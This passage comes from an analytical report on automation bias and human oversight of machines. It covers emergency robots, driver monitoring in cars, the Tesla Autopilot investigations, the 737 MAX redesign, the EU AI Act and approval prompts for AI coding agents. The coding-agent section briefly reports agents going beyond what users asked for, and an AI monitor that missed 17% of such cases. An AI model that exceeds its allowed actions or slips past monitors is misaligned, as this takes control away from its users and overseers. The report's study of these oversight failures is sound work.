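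The evidence on timing is stronger for the promise than for the apology. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the early and late apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). Only the late apology worked better than no message, but this is weaker evidence that timing matters than a significant difference between the two apologies would be.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the experiment in *When Should a Robot Apologize?* and found that 23% of participants followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. When the late message stayed on screen for only three seconds, 53% followed. Without an emergency, the difference was smaller, with 42% following after an early message and 50% after a late one.

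Both studies excluded people who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, who made up 29% of otherwise valid participants in the first study and about 45% in the second. These exclusions could exaggerate the benefit of a late message. To read it, people had to look at the robot as they left the room. Someone who ignored the robot and headed straight for the exit sign was more likely to fail the memory question and be excluded, which would leave a group unusually interested in the robot. Analysing everyone, including those who never noticed the message, would better estimate the effect an apology would have in a building.

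An effective apology can also restore trust that people were right to lose. Suppose half of the robots that get lost on the way to a meeting room have a lasting navigation fault, and all of them display the same apology, so a person who reads it still faces a 50% chance that the robot is faulty. If the apology leads that person to follow the robot instead of using the exit sign, it has changed their behaviour without giving them any reason to trust the robot more.

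By the h and f test, a routine apology reduces rejection of both correct and wrong directions. That helps people if the robot's first mistake was a one-off but harms them if it came from a continuing fault. The apology would be worth believing if the robot could display it only after passing a test of its map and sensors. This condition is more important because Robinette and colleagues recommend apologizing during the emergency, when people have little chance to check whether to accept the apology.

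### Robots that keep out of the way

The most direct way to stop people from following a machine into danger is to have it give no directions. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* proposes this for service robots in buildings, citing legal liability as well as the risk of overtrust. The study put 56 people, one at a time, in a virtual hotel corridor with four robots during a fire alarm. Each person experienced four robot behaviours: moving aside, into wall niches where there were any; travelling along the walls towards the exit; stopping in place; and driving down the middle of the corridor.

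People strongly preferred robots that moved aside, giving this behaviour an average rank of 1.3 out of 4. Driving down the middle came last, at 3.6. When the corridor had niches, people felt calmer if the robots used them.

These results show how robots can avoid obstructing or upsetting people, but they do not measure over-reliance, because the robots gave no directions for participants to follow or refuse. There was also no crowd, and a crowd might have made the robots harder to avoid.

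Removing the advice has the same effect as never following it, which meant ten fewer right answers in 100 in the earlier worked example. Whether a building would be safer without guide robots therefore depends on how well people get out by themselves. A robot adds little where the exits are well marked and familiar. If smoke blocks the usual way out and the robot has reliable information about another route, withholding its directions could lead to deaths.

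### How little success countermeasures have had

In 2017, Lyell and colleagues wrote that attempts to counter automation bias had met with little success. They cited five studies published between 2000 and 2010, on accountability, information about when a system is reliable, feedback on performance, exposure to failures, and training and prompts for aircrews. The experiments on cognitive forcing and on doubt in language models came later.

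Even the older evidence can be read more favourably. Lyell and colleagues list accountability and exposure to failures among the disappointing interventions, while Kupfer and colleagues say both reduced automation bias. A countermeasure can reduce errors and still leave many, so reviewers may disagree about whether it worked. It can also make people check more without improving their decisions, as the warning to recruiters did.

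The judgement is now too pessimistic about whether these designs can make people accept wrong advice less often. Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and having the system express doubt in the first person reduced acceptance of wrong medical answers. The judgement is closer to right if success means more correct answers overall. Cognitive forcing made no clear difference to that total, and first-person doubt improved it only in a test where half of the system's answers were wrong.

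Lyell and colleagues also warn against relying on better software to solve the problem, because people become worse at catching errors as a system becomes more accurate. That is a good reason to keep testing whether people can catch errors, but it doesn't justify preferring a less accurate system. If a machine makes ten errors in 100 cases and people catch half, five get through. If an improved version makes one error in 100 cases and people never catch it, only one gets through. The improved version is safer unless that one error does more harm than those five combined.

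## Safeguards in cars, aircraft and AI systems now in use

Most participants in the experiments on warnings and cognitive forcing used a design for a single session, so they had little time to find ways around it, whereas drivers have much longer. Many new cars offer partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no driver needed). A driver who stops watching will miss anything the car fails to detect, so manufacturers have added devices that monitor the driver.

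### How a car monitors its driver

The simplest device is a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side, so if the sensor registers no force for a while, the car displays a reminder. A driver can prevent the reminder by nudging the wheel occasionally while reading a phone. Some cars have a touch-sensitive wheel instead, but this also detects only the driver's hands, not whether the driver is paying attention.

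A camera facing the driver estimates where the head or eyes are pointing, so it can detect a driver who is reading a phone but not one who is looking at the road without paying attention.

If the driver does not respond to a reminder, the car goes through a timed sequence of stronger measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, sets limits for this sequence in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. Before 20 seconds it should add a third kind or begin to slow down, and it should be slowing by 35 seconds. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. When a tester looked away from the road and held a phone-sized foam block in both hands, a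 Lexus system sounded its alerts after four seconds and began slowing after 16.

The slowdown protects a driver who has fallen ill or asleep, while the lockout discourages drivers who can respond from ignoring the alerts. Neither does much about short lapses. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 300 metres in the 10 seconds that IIHS allows before the alerts begin.

The main drawback of attention reminders is that they annoy drivers, which matters if drivers respond by switching the monitoring off. They do not make people reject correct output, as warnings attached to an AI system's answers do. In *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, a survey of owners whose cars had a driver-facing camera, 70% said they would want the system again. Only 4% had turned it off in their settings, mainly because of annoyance or too many alerts. They may be the drivers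 who need it most, since people who often look away get the most alerts.

### What drivers learn to do

The clearest evidence of people adapting to a safeguard comes from 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded how they responded to its reminders. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they drove over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

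The Car Guide's *Distracted Drivers Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* adds that drivers responded too slowly to stop the alerts from escalating in only 72 cases, 16 of which ended in a lockout. Drivers therefore answered about 98% of the alerts in time, but this doesn't prove that the alerts kept them attentive. Many had learned the timing of the alerts, and some used this knowledge to carry on with distracting activities, pausing only for the quick movements needed to silence them. IIHS president David Harkey said these drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

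At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the torque sensor, so the study is evidence against that sensor, not cameras. The study also didn't include drivers who got no reminders, and they might have paid even less attention.

A companion study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, followed three groups of drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it, and was at least as distracted at the start of the month as at the end. In other cases, people multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the system. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers could not say whether that explained the differences.

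Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they may choose quiet stretches of road where they would have picked up a phone anyway. But some of the change probably comes from handing over the steering. An earlier field study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers were more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist, which controls speed and steering, than when driving manually, but not when using adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed.

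Not all studies find that drivers pay less attention with partial automation. In the experimental part of AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, and the researchers suggest that they may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. However, drivers in a test session know they are being measured, and a workload measure does not show what they are thinking about. Supervising a car can be tiring, which may be one reason people stop doing it when they are not being studied.

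### The investigation of Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved it. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, set aside 489 of these, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The rest fell into three categories:

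| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and for more than ten in 19. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in roughly 120 metres. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could establish the driver's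 response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

As with other accident reports, the sample leaves out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash, so it cannot show how often Autopilot users miss hazards or whether they would have crashed less without it. NHTSA also warned that Tesla's data are incomplete, because it mostly receives crash data when a device such as an airbag fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

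The investigation is much stronger evidence about the safeguard. Tesla's monitoring had classed the drivers in these crashes as engaged, yet many of them did not respond to a hazard in plain view. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among manufacturers for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely, and added that the name "Autopilot" may lead people to overtrust the car.

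In the 111 accidental Tesla overrides, taking over from the machine was so easy that drivers could do it without noticing, whereas on the Ethiopian 737 MAX it required too much force. A Tesla driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

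Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resume lane-keeping automatically. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of both kinds of system and favours the kind that stays on. The survey is weaker evidence than the crashes because owners choose their cars and may make their driving sound better than it is.

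### The December 2023 recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in the United States, about two million, and changed them with a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five remedies:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer was off | An optional setting in which overriding Autosteer also cancels cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
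| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Alerts were hard to see | Larger text, placed higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y) |

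NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the update by the end of 2025. That figure does not show how many drivers use the first remedy, which was off by default on cars already on the road. NHTSA's testers found that drivers could switch it on and off even while the car was moving.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 to check whether the recall had worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal and five involving accidental overrides. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries. The agency's testers also covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

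Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is between four and five a month, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds. This large drop doesn't establish that the recall reduced crashes, because the later count was preliminary, owners received the update at different times, and some crashes are reported to the regulator months later. Measuring the recall's effect also requires the miles that cars drove on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

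Regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires constant supervision. It relies entirely on cameras, and its software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. A driver who waits for the car's warning gets no help when the system fails to detect poor visibility, so the warning needs to improve as much as the driver's attention does.

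NHTSA was still pursuing this investigation in July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A separate inquiry concerns traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, and NHTSA's questions to Tesla include whether the car adequately warns drivers of what it is about to do (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deadly crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly on. The federal records are redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the driver, the system or another road user was at fault.

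### Safety ratings and international rules

When IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 systems in March 2024, it judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table, drawn from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, shows five of them.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Lets the driver steer without switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
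| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

The overall rating does not reliably show how well a car detects inattention. Ford's system monitors drivers better than the two above it, but IIHS rated it poor overall, partly because drivers can use it with other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched off. IIHS tested the Teslas with pre-recall software, so their ratings do not show whether the recall helped.

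The ratings also measure the design of the safeguards, not their results. IIHS staff looked away from the road on purpose and timed the car's response. An ordinary driver who has learned the timing may always look back at the road before the warnings escalate. A good rating is a reason to expect fewer long lapses in attention, but only crash or field data could confirm it.

Manufacturers can ignore a poor rating, but they must follow the rules in places where a car needs approval before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets such rules for driver assistance. The European Union applies it, but the United States does not, because it lets manufacturers certify their own cars.

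The regulation requires the car to check whether the driver is engaged, including where they are looking. If they look away for more than about five seconds, the car must alert them to look back, and it must escalate the warnings if they don't. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Manufacturers must also prevent drivers who have been inattentive repeatedly or for a long time from reactivating the system during the same trip.

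The regulation requires the driver's steering and braking to take priority over the system's, and it limits the force needed to override the steering. A system may stay on while the driver steers, as IIHS recommends. It must also show clearly whether it is on, which addresses the confusion behind Tesla's accidental overrides, in which drivers took control without knowing it. The regulation also bars manufacturers from misleading customers about what a system can do.

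These are minimum standards, and a driver could still glance up every four seconds without taking in much. But the driver at least has to look at the road, which nudging a steering wheel does not require.

### The redesigned 737 MAX

Designers have less reason to worry about adaptation when a safeguard removes the fault instead of monitoring the person. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft until November 2020, when it approved a revised design. The changes to MCAS, the program that had pushed the nose down, and to the information pilots receive affect reliance in different ways:

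| Before | After | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS used one angle sensor at a time | MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much, with a warning to the crew | Prevents the false command and makes the fault visible |
| MCAS could push the nose down again and again | It can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep | Ends the repeated struggle |
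| Its commands could add up to more than pilots could counter with the control column | Pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column | Makes an override easier |
| The sensor-disagreement alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft | Makes the fault visible |
| The manual omitted MCAS, and pilots moving from older 737s needed no simulator training | Pilots learn about MCAS and practise faults in a simulator, including moving the tail by hand | Helps pilots recognise the fault and override it |

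The FAA also approved revised emergency checklists. The checklist for unwanted tail movement covers controlling airspeed and having both pilots turn the hand wheel together, two steps that might have helped the Ethiopian crew.

Comparing the sensors is the most important change because it works even if the pilots do nothing. A false sensor reading triggered MCAS on both flights, so this change alone would probably have prevented both crashes. No MAX has crashed because of MCAS since the aircraft returned to service, but the effect of the training can't be separated from that of the other changes because they were all introduced together.

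On the Boeing 737 MAX, one bad sensor can still set off a false stall warning, shake the control column and produce conflicting speed readings. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must fit both to existing aircraft within three years of the certification of the largest model, the MAX 10. The second change makes it easier to override an alarm, so its value will depend on whether pilots silence only false ones; the crew of Air France 447 disregarded a correct stall warning.

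### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies the same ideas to software that makes or informs decisions about people. Its Article 14 covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Developers have to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
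- remain aware of automation bias, which the law names explicitly
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard listed in Article 14. In the experiments, the airline pilots acted on a false fire warning even though they knew better, and warning the recruiters did not clearly improve their choices.

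For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checking is important because Skitka's students gained nothing from monitoring the same aid in pairs. But two officials who check separately may still make the same mistake if both have seen the system's proposed match.

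These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Evidence on whether Article 14 improves oversight will therefore not be available for years.

### Approval prompts and AI-written code

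Programmers supervise AI agents that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Many of these agents ask for permission before an action that could do damage. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

A figure that high could come from careful supervision, as in the earlier worked example, or from people who press "yes" out of habit and refuse only when they want the work done differently. Researchers would need to know which requests were harmful to tell the two apart.

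Anthropic treated the figure as a sign of approval fatigue and built a second AI model to decide on most requests instead. In its tests, this model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. If ten of every 10,000 actions were harmful, at those rates the model would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic published no matching figures for people, so it is unknown whether they do better. People who approve 93% of requests would refuse 700 of the 10,000. Even if those refusals included all ten harmful actions, the other 690 would be mistakes or have some other reason.

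Another 2026 Anthropic study of its users found that newcomers let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, rather than becoming complacent. The data do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments, and they come from the company that sells the product.

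Programmers also review finished code before merging it into the shared version. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose output of code changes rose to 2.09 times its baseline with AI tools. The share of changes that were merged stayed flat, as did the share that developers later reverted, or undid. If reviewers had been letting through much worse code, reversals might have risen, so the result is mildly reassuring.

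A flat merge rate does not show whether the review was adequate. Reviewers could have examined twice as much code with the same care, or approved changes at the usual rate after a quicker look. Revert counts can also miss faults, because somebody must notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and choose to undo it. Developers often repair a fault with new code instead, and a security weakness may go unnoticed for years.

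Harm can also increase while the revert rate stays constant. Suppose a team used to merge 1,000 changes a month and revert 20. If it now merges 2,090 and reverts the same 2%, about 42 faulty changes a month get past the reviewers. The team may gladly accept that for twice the output, but its reviewers are not catching a larger share of the faults. A better test would be to plant known faults in a random sample of changes, then count how many the reviewers catch and how many sound changes they reject.

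### Whether a human check adds safety

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly cannot. A government that trusts this oversight may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. When the algorithm causes harm, the official who approved its output takes the blame, while the agency that bought the algorithm and the company that built it escape much of the responsibility.

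Tesla tells drivers who use its driver assistance that they must supervise the car, but NHTSA found that the system's controls did not ensure that they did. Manufacturers can share the blame when a driver is inattentive. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to an Autopilot user who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and one third to Tesla.

The usual reply to Green is that oversight fails when it is a formality, and that people can do it well if they have authority, time and information. The evidence supports this, most strongly for information. Judges had the authority to depart from risk scores, but in one study most of them used it badly. Extra time to think did not clearly improve choices in the meal experiment. The child-welfare workers and the clinicians reading electrocardiograms could examine the case for themselves, and both groups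 were comparatively good at rejecting wrong outputs.

Someone who spots an error needs the authority and time to act on it. But even with both, an official who sees only the algorithm's score and the data behind it has little basis for a useful override.

Green would keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. An agency could gather that evidence by running the algorithm on old cases with known outcomes, with and without a human check, and comparing the number of errors people corrected with the number they introduced. Article 14 sets no threshold for either number, so an organisation could give its staff every power the article lists without finding out whether they catch any mistakes.
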